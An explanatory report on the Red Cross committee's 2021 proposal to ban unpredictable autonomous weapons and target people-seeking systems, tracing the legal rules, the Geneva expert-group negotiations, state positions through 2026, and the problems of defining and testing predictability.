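# The proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons

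## What the Red Cross committee proposed in May 2021

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Simple ones have been in service for decades. On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation in Geneva that promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, asked states to adopt new binding rules for autonomous weapons. Its first proposal was a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on all the others.

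### From activation to strike

Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, presented the proposal to diplomats in a speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, in which he said that autonomous weapons "fire themselves". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which sets out its legal views more fully, explains how this works. A person activates or launches the weapon. Its sensors then take readings of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, a general pattern that represents what the user wants to hit, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle together with its speed and direction. When something fits the pattern, the weapon strikes it.

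A loitering munition circles over an area looking for something to attack. If it carries a profile for enemy radars, the person who launches it can know the area, the flight time and the kind of signal that will trigger it, but not which radar it will hit, exactly where or when, or what will be next to the radar at that moment. Better sensors would reduce mistakes, but the user still would not know these things, because the strike is triggered by something in the environment that the user did not pick out. Maurer gives the example of a weapon whose sensor reacts to civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transports. It starts striking every bus over a wide area, and the user cannot switch it off.

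This broad definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines as a crude case. The position and its background paper (ICRC 2021) list air defences on warships, "active protection" systems that shoot at munitions approaching a tank, and some loitering weapons and missiles. The definition excludes a drone that flies itself to a target someone has chosen, and software that only advises the human who decides.

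### The law that already applies

Nobody in this debate disputes that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers autonomous weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out the most important rules. The rule of distinction allows the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be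 military.

These rules bind people rather than machines, and applying them takes judgement about particular circumstances. In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it stays active, would comply with the rules. Some lawyers hold instead that the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, a reading that Boulanin and colleagues report and reject.

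The law also forbids indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, and the difference between the two explains some of the wording of the proposed ban. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal or expected circumstances of use, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on how someone used a weapon on a given occasion. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who sets an autonomous weapon to strike enemy troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could well trigger it too. The same weapon might be lawful in an empty desert.

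### The forum in Geneva

The ICRC cannot make law, so it addressed its proposal to states, above all the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 128 parties. UNODA describes the treaty as a framework with five protocols, each on a different kind of weapon or munition. Any party may propose another protocol. Supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol, which outlawed blinding lasers before any army had used them.

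These states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts, as Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to all the parties, and their delegations conduct the discussions. By 2019 it had adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies in full and that responsibility stays with humans. According to UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, states have not agreed on a definition of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the term used in UN papers. However, the group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally defines such a weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, which is close to the ICRC's wording.

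The expert group decides by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN disarmament office, explain that this means no state formally objects. Consensus requires less than unanimity, since a government can dislike parts of a text, record its reservations and still let the text through. But one determined state can block any decision. Some states, with Mexico especially blunt, therefore complain that consensus works as a de facto veto.

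### The wording of the ban

The ICRC's first recommendation was that states should "expressly" rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, "notably because of their indiscriminate effects". The ICRC thought the best way to do this was to prohibit autonomous weapon systems "designed or used" in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

The phrase "designed or used" follows the legal distinction between weapons and attacks. The ban would cover some systems wherever they were deployed, because of their design. The ICRC's main candidate is a weapon with machine learning that changes its own targeting parameters during use, so that what triggers it may change from one day to the next. Its later paper adds certain swarms, whose members interact in ways that no commander could reasonably anticipate. Other systems would fall under the ban only on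 some occasions, for instance when a commander activates one without knowing what objects in the area could trigger it. The ICRC compares that to firing blind. In 2021 it based its argument almost entirely on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which supports "designed" much better than "used". It later justified "used" by linking it to the rule against indiscriminate attacks.

"Effects" refers to what happens in the world: what triggers a strike, what the strike hits and who else gets hurt. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the expert group, had distinguished knowing the process by which a system carries out its task from knowing the outcome. On its face, the 2021 clause is about outcomes, but much of the reasoning behind it is about process, particularly the "black box" of machine learning, where people struggle to follow how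 a system gets from input to output. The ICRC has since asked for a ban on weapons whose "functioning and effects" cannot be understood, which brings process into the rule itself. The choice between the two wordings matters for a weapon whose inner workings are opaque but which has behaved consistently in tests.

The ICRC accepts that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to a degree, since the user never knows the exact target, time and place. Without "sufficiently", the clause would therefore ban all of them. The word has to separate tolerable from intolerable uncertainty, but the 2021 text attaches no number or test to it. The background paper implies that the purpose is to ensure people know enough to apply the law, which includes being able to "reasonably anticipate what would trigger" a strike. The later paper refers to a reasonable degree of certainty.

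The three verbs apply at different times. To understand the weapon, a user must know what its sensors measure, what its target profile contains and how it can fail or be fooled. Before activating it, the user must predict the possible strikes and keep them within legal bounds. Afterwards, somebody must be able to explain what the weapon did. If it hits a school bus and nobody can say why, there is little hope of holding anyone to account. Read strictly, the "and" between the verbs means that a weapon failing on any one of them is banned. That reading may not be reliable, because the ICRC's later paper switches between "and" and "or" without comment.

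The ICRC said it looked forward to working out with states "what exactly would fall under the purview" of the proposed rules, and it did not present its proposals as final text.

### Weapons against people, and limits on the rest

The second recommendation would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". The ICRC argued first on ethical grounds that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. It also argued on legal grounds, because nobody may attack soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), such as those who are wounded or surrendering. People surrender in many ways, and a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. The ICRC does not believe that anyone can write a target profile that accounts for this.

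The ban covers only weapons that aim at people directly, so a system that attacks a tank with a crew inside would instead come under the limits below. Maurer named tanks among the objects that autonomous weapons might still target.

In 2021 the ICRC knew of no one using autonomous weapons against people, apart from anti-personnel landmines, but this was already in some doubt. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a response from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, quoted a UN panel on the fighting in Libya in March 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces. Its sentence does not distinguish between the two kinds of weapon and describes them as engaging their targets "remotely", so it does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected a person by itself.

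Everything outside the two bans would remain lawful within limits. The third recommendation lists four kinds:

- Targets, for example only objects that are military by nature. A warship stays a military objective, whereas a requisitioned truck is one only while soldiers are using it.
- Duration, area and scale. The longer a weapon stays active and the further it roams, the likelier it is that the facts the user relied on have changed.
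- Situations of use, for example only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- Human supervision, with a real chance to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The ICRC based these limits largely on what armed forces were already doing. Most autonomous weapons in 2021 fired at objects such as missiles, for short periods, away from civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC was worried that development was heading towards more mobile weapons, longer missions, use in cities and machine learning.

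### A two-tier approach

Diplomats now use the term "two-tier approach" for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, although the phrase does not appear in the 2021 position. The loitering munition shows how the tiers would apply. If its software keeps revising what counts as a radar after launch, the ban would cover the weapon because of its design. If the software is fixed but a commander sends the munition over a city without knowing what else there emits a similar signal, the ban would cover that use. The same munition would be allowed if it were sent, under supervision, for an hour over a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic.

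The limits also affect which weapons are banned. The ICRC had observed in 2019 that restricting a system's task, area and running time makes its consequences more predictable, so a commander who accepts tight limits can keep a weapon outside the ban. Limits help much less when the unpredictability comes from the software itself.

The ICRC was therefore asking for a ban on only some autonomous weapons. Its advocacy paper of June 2026, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, says this explicitly. For example, the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes a ship's missile defence, which navies would keep. News coverage in 2021 could have given a different impression. Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) opened by reporting a call to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and mentioned rules to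 "prohibit and regulate" only further down.

### How the ICRC got there

The ICRC first voiced concern in public in 2011 and asked for binding law ten years later. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a statement to a CCW meeting that April, stressed that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". The ICRC says it has called for internationally agreed limits since that year. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) contains the idea behind the later proposed ban: weapons that set their own goals, or learn and adapt their functioning, "would by their nature be unpredictable". The paper also compared three options for states, which were to strengthen their national reviews of new weapons, define the problematic systems, or work out how much human control the law and ethics require. The ICRC favoured the third, along with better reviews.

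The committee's 2019 working paper drew on a meeting with experts in civilian robotics and distinguished reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). In a later committee study, Boulanin and colleagues sorted the means of control into three groups: limits on how the weapon operates, control of the environment around it, and human supervision. The limits in the 2021 position are largely the same.

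Until 2021, the ICRC had left open whether limits on autonomous weapons should be law, policy standards or shared practice. In May 2021 it said it was "convinced" that they should be legally binding, and it named two categories of weapon to prohibit. It still welcomed political declarations and good-practice guidance as a complement.

Article 36 cared most about the proposal's structure. It saw a consensus forming around prohibitions combined with regulation, and pointed to a French defence ethics committee that had reasoned similarly, though with different terms and rules. Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* quoted Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, who called the announcement "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC's stance had strongly affected earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Paul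 Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected many states to take their cues from the announcement. If they did, he said, the debate would turn to the meaning of the terms, starting with what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

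## The arguments for a new ban and for relying on existing law

States argued about the terms, as Scharre expected, but they also kept arguing about whether to write new rules at all. By September 2026, when the expert group finished three years of drafting, the ICRC, campaign groups and many governments wanted a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. Russia, Türkiye, the United States and, less bluntly, India preferred to rely on existing law. China and several European governments accepted the idea of a ban but had proposed narrower ones.

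### The ICRC's reasons

The humanitarian argument rests on trends that already worried the ICRC in 2021. The ICRC now sees militaries loosening the limits on where and against what they use autonomous weapons, adding AI to targeting, and developing swarms. It also argues that these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy will try to hack them, feed them false signals and disguise targets, and because they may interact with other systems in ways nobody foresaw.

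The legal argument is about what a person can know when they activate a weapon. If the weapon is opaque, both the lawyer who reviews it before it enters service and the commander who later uses it may be unable to work out what it will do. Even a well-understood weapon may strike something whose legal status has changed since launch. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

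The ICRC accepts that existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons outright. It wants a treaty to name them, so that developers and soldiers know where the limits are, and to add rules that the law lacks. In March 2026, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the ICRC told the expert group that the group's text should go beyond restating the law by clarifying how it applies to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures. In a joint appeal that August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric noted that manufacturers have also asked for clarity, as reported in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*.

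Past weapons bans are another argument for banning unpredictable autonomous weapons early, as the ICRC wants. States first tried restrictions and precautions for landmines, and most banned anti-personnel mines only after the harm was plain. But they banned certain exploding bullets in 1868, before armies used them widely, and later did the same with blinding lasers. These precedents are less similar than they seem, though, because those bans identified weapons by what they do to a human body, whereas unpredictability depends partly on what the user knows.

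The ethical argument mostly supports the other proposed ban, on weapons that target people. Guterres and Spoljaric called such targeting a "moral red line", and JURIST quotes an ICRC expert who said it reduces human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The August ICRC paper adds practical dangers: police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might obtain them. The paper proposed a clause against any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person.

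The ICRC asked for less on unpredictable weapons that month. As a starting point for negotiations, it was content to keep a draft clause against using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, along with a separate requirement of predictability. The expert group's final report included neither. The following week, the ICRC told a preparatory meeting that states could and should settle the ban on unpredictable weapons in treaty negotiations, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

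### The campaigners' test: meaningful human control

Stop Killer Robots (a coalition of campaign groups), Human Rights Watch and Article 36 also want prohibitions combined with regulation, but they put human control at the centre, where the ICRC's first recommendation puts predictability. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* describes a prohibition on systems that do not allow for meaningful human control as a "red line". For these groups, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability matter because they help users understand what will trigger a strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls this "functional understanding" and treats it as one key component of control.

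What else control includes is clearest from Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep a draft paragraph with four parts:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
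- assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The ICRC also thinks the law requires human control, but it does not insist that a treaty include the phrase. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that the principle should guide how states draft and interpret an instrument "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement".

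The ICRC's predictability test and the campaigners' control test can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a weapon with fixed, well-tested software hunts tanks in an empty desert for an hour, and nobody can call it back. Its user may know enough about what it will hit that the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons would not apply, although the weapon would break the ICRC's separate supervision requirement. A campaigner could argue that it should be banned outright because no human can stop it. Both would ban a weapon that rewrites its own target profile, the ICRC because nobody can predict it and the campaigners because nobody can meaningfully control what they do not understand. The control test therefore covers more weapons, but it depends on a phrase that Russia and the United States both reject.

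The campaigners also put more weight on weapons that target people. Article 36 wants a categorical ban on these weapons. It objects to reducing people to objects for a sensor to detect, and thinks that checking training data for bias would be too weak a protection against discriminatory killing. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing, calls for the same ban but not for a separate one on unpredictable weapons. It criticizes the expert group for not addressing weapons that target people, and says a growing focus on legal compliance risked playing down human control. Human Rights Watch also wanted this ban and references to human rights law, but said both could wait for treaty negotiations.

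Their case is also about accountability. Article 36 argues that users can fairly be held responsible for what a weapon does only if they had real control over its effects.

Austria wants a protocol that sets the same legal limits for every state. In September 2026 its delegation warned, according to the United Nations transcript, against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. For example, if one state thinks humanitarian law requires an operator who can stop every strike, and another thinks good testing and a trained commander are enough, both can claim to obey the same rule.

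### Russia and Türkiye

At the same meeting, Russia's delegation maintained its position that international law applies in full and that there are no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions or bans. It called human control important for complying with the law, but said that states should decide its forms and methods. It also saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons that could reduce harm in war.

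Russia argued in a 2024 submission to the UN that machines can make fewer mistakes than operators, whose errors may come from their mental or physical state or from their moral and religious attitudes. It said machines can also guide weapons more accurately towards military targets. Russia warned against dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" to suit the political preferences of some states, and held that appeals to humanity and public conscience cannot by themselves justify a ban. It also said that "meaningful human control" has no general relation to law and only politicises the discussion.

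Yet Russia's submission lists ways to exercise control that are nearly the same as those the ICRC asks for: limits on types of target, limits on duration, area and scale, and timely intervention and deactivation. Russia objects to having an outside rule determine which of them it must apply and how strictly.

The Russian Federation already held this view in 2021, when it wrote in a paper that the law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for highly autonomous weapons. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), finds the position consistent but contrasts it with Russia's conduct in Ukraine, where civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120 percent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. Pilots steer some of the drones he describes by fibre-optic cable, so these cases provide little evidence about whether autonomous weapons would be more accurate.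 The cases do weaken the idea that human control ensures compliance with the law. That is a problem for the campaigners too, since a person in full control of a weapon can still choose to hit civilians.

Türkiye was more concerned with how its agreement might later be interpreted. On 4 September 2026, hours before the expert group adopted its report, the Turkish delegation read out its understandings of the text, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It said that the report would create no new obligations and that the word "must" reflected only the duties each state already had. It also said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that nothing in the report obliged anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye repeated its position that the group's work should not be a step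 towards a binding treaty or the basis for one.

The caution about "must" arose because Türkiye did not want its consent to the report to count as an admission that the rules in it were customary law. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which sets out many of the rules on attacks and requires legal reviews of new weapons. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, generally applies to states even if they have not joined a treaty containing the same rules.

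### The United States and its allies

*Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States put forward with Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, makes the most detailed case for relying on existing law. It would prohibit weapons designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive harm to civilians, or to carry out strikes for which no commander or operator would be responsible. It would also allow states to develop autonomous weapons only if their effects in attacks are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" as the principles of distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances, a condition close to the ICRC's clause.

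The measures to achieve this include rigorous testing, legal reviews, and consideration of limits on targets, duration and area. A soldier may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence, which depends on how well they are expected to work, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. The draft does not require that anyone be able to explain a strike afterwards. Under Article 7, nothing in it creates a legal obligation or permits departure from one.

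Even so, some of its language appealed to critics. In 2024 the chair of the expert group put a similar sentence about anticipating and controlling effects into his draft, and Article 36 welcomed it as a reason for firmer limits on time, area and scale.

In a 2024 submission, the United States argued that new bans could backfire by slowing the development of "smart" weapons and leaving armies with "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians. It pointed out that navies and air defence units had used systems such as Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot for decades without legal controversy. It also argued that the law regulates how people use a weapon, and that the type of algorithm inside matters no more than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. This is a direct objection to singling out machine learning. The worry about "dumb" weapons has more force against a broad ban than against one limited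 to weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee, because an army could not count on the precision of such weapons to spare anyone.

The United States also separates judgement from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike has control of the weapon but exercises little judgement. Taking control away from a human can also help achieve what the human wants, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. US policy therefore calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the situation.

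Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), think such a flexible standard can weaken under pressure. They cite accounts that Israel's Lavender system generated so many human targets in Gaza that operators spent about twenty seconds on each before approving a strike. Lavender only advised people, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but such quick approvals are very close to the button-pressing that the United States itself describes as a failure of judgement.

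In 2024, the United States held that the time was not right for a treaty. It said states should first clarify how existing law applies, then look for gaps, and only then consider new rules. A State Department spokesperson had told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a binding text amid such deep differences was "likely to fail".

Little of this changed under the new US administration in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists ten sponsors of the draft articles, and its 2025 counterpart lists eleven; both include the United States. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, US delegates refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) that month still named the United States and Russia among the opponents of new binding instruments.

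By September the United States had changed its wording. According to the United Nations transcript, it praised the expert group's paragraphs on "control and human judgment". A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to qualify both nouns. In the agreed phrase it applies only to "judgment", which fits the American view that software can supply some of the control. The American delegation then asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. It spoke of developing "an instrument" without saying whether this should be binding.

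India's statement at that meeting was more about the pace of the talks and the effect of rules on technology than about whether the law has gaps. It called the agreed elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted the group to keep deliberating, with time for states to compare how they apply the elements at home. India said that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies, a point it said it had made "time and again". It also said that states live in "different security realities".

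### Narrower bans: European governments and China

European governments, including France and Germany, have proposed banning only weapons that operate wholly outside human control, and regulating the rest. This test sounds similar to the campaigners' but would ban far fewer weapons. A weakly supervised weapon is still under some control, so it would be regulated, not banned. A weapon that learns in use might also only be regulated if a commander sets its mission and can switch it off, although the ICRC would ban it.

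These governments would deal with learning mainly through the regulations. In September 2026 France said experts still had to discuss limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. Norway regretted that the report did not require human authorisation for important changes to missions and targets, and added that states had yet to decide "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie".

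They are also flexible about legal form. Norway and Switzerland want a binding instrument but would combine it with guidelines or political commitments. France could support a mandate to negotiate, but was ready to work on a different mandate that everybody could accept.

China separates "unacceptable" from "acceptable" autonomous weapons, and would prohibit the former and regulate the latter. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

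1. Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal charge and has the means to deliver it.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

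The fifth characteristic is close to the ICRC's worry about machine learning. But the paper proposes a ban, modelled on the blinding lasers protocol, only for weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The ban would therefore exclude a weapon with a working off switch, however unpredictable, and a weapon designed to tell a tank from a bus, even if it did so badly. Existing law already bans any weapon with the fourth characteristic. On this reading, the ban would cover only a small part of what is unlawful today, and armies seem to have little reason to want a weapon they could neither aim nor stop.

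China describes its list as "not limited to" these five characteristics but does not say whether adding more would widen the category or narrow it. It is also unclear how to classify a weapon with only four of them, because "acceptable" weapons must always be under human control and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. China encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. It would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, much as Russia would.

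China had used almost the same list in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. A Lawfare commentary that year suggested that banning weapons that fit this definition could be symbolic, while implicitly legitimising others. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who judged that the definition sets an "extremely high threshold". But the Chinese delegates they interviewed did not think it narrow, because they expected weapons with no human oversight to exist soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. In September 2026 China supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus and did not return to the five characteristics.

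### Where the positions part

Governments disagree first over whether a weapons reviewer could apply the ICRC's criterion, "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and whether it would forbid anything that is now lawful. No government in these talks defends a weapon whose effects its user cannot foresee, and the American draft would itself keep states from developing one. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, acknowledged on 3 September 2026 that some delegations saw terms in the paragraph on understanding these weapons as neither agreed in humanitarian law nor open to a shared interpretation.

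The other disagreement is over whether new rules should be binding and whether states should make them by consensus. In den Bosch had just deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Singapore argued for patience because a treaty without the states that can build and use these weapons would hardly be effective. Campaigners reply that waiting for those states gives them a veto. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, an article in Ethik und Militär, blames a few highly militarised states for using consensus to dilute the group's reports. Stop Killer Robots cares less about the forum than about starting negotiations. South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate but would keep the talks inside the CCW, where Russia, Türkiye and the United States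 could each block the result.

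## Whether unpredictability can be defined and tested, and what a ban would add

To apply the ICRC's criterion, a weapons reviewer would have to know what "understood", "predicted" and "explained" each require, and how much of each is enough.

### Understanding, predicting and explaining

A weapon can be understandable, predictable or explainable without being all three. An anti-vehicle mine is easy to understand, and anyone can explain why it went off, but the soldier who lays it cannot predict which vehicle will drive over it. An image-recognition program might identify tanks correctly 99 times in 100 on a test range. Its users could then predict its results there fairly well, even if no engineer could say which features of the image it relies on.

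The ICRC's 2021 background paper connects the three more tightly, arguing that machine learning makes the process inside a weapon extremely hard to understand "and, therefore, to predict and explain". This is convincing for the process but less so for the outcome, because people often predict the behaviour of things they do not understand. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

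*Mystery Machines*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), introduces Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report on military AI, which treats predictability and understandability as separate properties. UNIDIR found it unclear how the two properties bear on compliance with existing law, let alone future rules, and how anyone could measure or enforce the right thresholds for them.

Unpredictability is also different from technical failure. In its 2019 working paper, the ICRC called reliability a concern in all complex systems and predictability a particular problem of autonomous ones. When a munition's fuse goes off early, a part has failed, and better manufacturing may fix it. But a munition can also dive on an airport radar because the radar's signal fits its target profile. Every part has then worked as designed, yet the user has hit something they did not foresee. A munition that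 fails to explode one time in twenty is unreliable, but a commander can plan around that, and the failure rate alone would not bring it under the ICRC's ban.

The US military classes both problems as "failure". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines the term to include malfunctions, coding errors, decoys, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". This broad definition makes sense for an organisation that wants to prevent wrongful strikes whatever their cause. A ban on unpredictability would need a narrower definition, since any weapon can malfunction.

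### How much is sufficient

No autonomous weapon is fully predictable, so the proposed ban depends on what counts as "sufficiently" predictable. That depends on who has to make the prediction and what they have to predict.

Although the designer knows most about the software, the ICRC also wants reviewers and users to understand the weapon, and its 2026 paper treats a failure of understanding during review or use as a problem. A commander needs to know what will trigger a strike and when the weapon is likely to go wrong, but does not need to read code. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires training to ensure that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy functions and where its limits are, including when an enemy is interfering with it.

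The reviewer and the commander also predict different things. A reviewer can establish how the weapon behaves, for instance that it attacks transmitters with a certain frequency and pulse pattern. The effects of that behaviour depend on which transmitters are in the area and who is near them, and only the commander can find that out. The ICRC's 2026 paper divides the weapon's behaviour into four parts. The target profile must describe a real military objective, the sensor must measure the right signals, the software must respond to them correctly, and the munition must hit what the software selected. A test that measures only the munition's accuracy would reveal little about whether the weapon attacks the right things.

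It is harder to say how good the predictions must be. In a 2026 paper, the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm, because its predictability would rest on "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". But test results for any weapon are probabilities. An artillery shell, for example, lands within a certain distance of its aim point half the time. The objection makes more sense if it is about the inputs, because nobody can list all the situations a swarm might meet, so nobody knows which probabilities apply.

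A single permitted error rate would not work well, because a mistake that destroys an empty truck matters less than one that destroys an ambulance. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires testing "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended strike. Engineers are used to requirements that vary in this way. The ICRC noted in a 2019 paper that industry standards for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for predictability and reliability, along with limits on where and how the machines operate. This shows that regulators can use predictability as a criterion, although these civilian machines, unlike weapons, generally don't face opponents who are trying to deceive them.

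### What machine learning changes

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* explains that a machine-learning system derives its rules from data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning system's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the amount and quality of its data.

A weapon can be a "black box" without being erratic. If engineers freeze the software after training, it will generally respond to the same input in the same way, and they can test it like any other component. The US argument that the type of algorithm should not matter is strongest for such systems. But testers who do not know which features the system relies on cannot easily tell which changes in its surroundings will cause errors. They may test it in rain, dust and darkness, for example, but not think to test it near a type of fence that makes it fail.

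War is likely to produce such changes, as armies move to new terrain, civilians replace their equipment, and the enemy looks for inputs that fool the software. The ICRC's 2019 paper adds that image-recognition systems have no understanding of meaning or context, so they "make mistakes that a human never would". A commander's intuition is therefore a poor guide to what the weapon might confuse with a tank.

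A weapon that keeps learning in use poses a more basic problem, because its software changes after testers have examined it and lawyers have approved it. The original test results might still be a good guide if the software can change only within narrow bounds, for instance by making the weapon fire less readily. If it can add new kinds of target, the results are little help in predicting what it will do next. Retraining a weapon between missions is less troubling, provided that someone tests the new version before it is used.

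### What testing can show

Testers can set an upper limit on a weapon's error rate, but only for the conditions they tested, so trials in a desert don't establish the error rate in a port. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate in those conditions is below about 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Simulations make it practical to run that many trials, but they include only the situations that somebody thought to simulate.

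Directive 3000.09 makes approval conditional on testing, training and doctrine that together give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapons must also finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of parts and which nobody designed.

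Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A modified version needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Changes made to a system after its first operational tests require more testing, and the armed service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that also call for tests.

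The directive does not specifically address weapons that learn during use, but these rules are poorly suited to them. A weapon that substantially rewrites its own targeting algorithm in flight would need a new approval before it could attack. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram AI systems quickly to correct unintended behaviour. The Pentagon therefore wants the evidence about a system to be updated as quickly as its software.

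Parts of the directive are close to the ICRC's wording. The directive requires designs that let the relevant staff inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data, to a degree appropriate to the consequences of a wrongful strike. This requirement applies to the technology in general, so it does not clearly require an explanation of each strike. The directive is also policy rather than law, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

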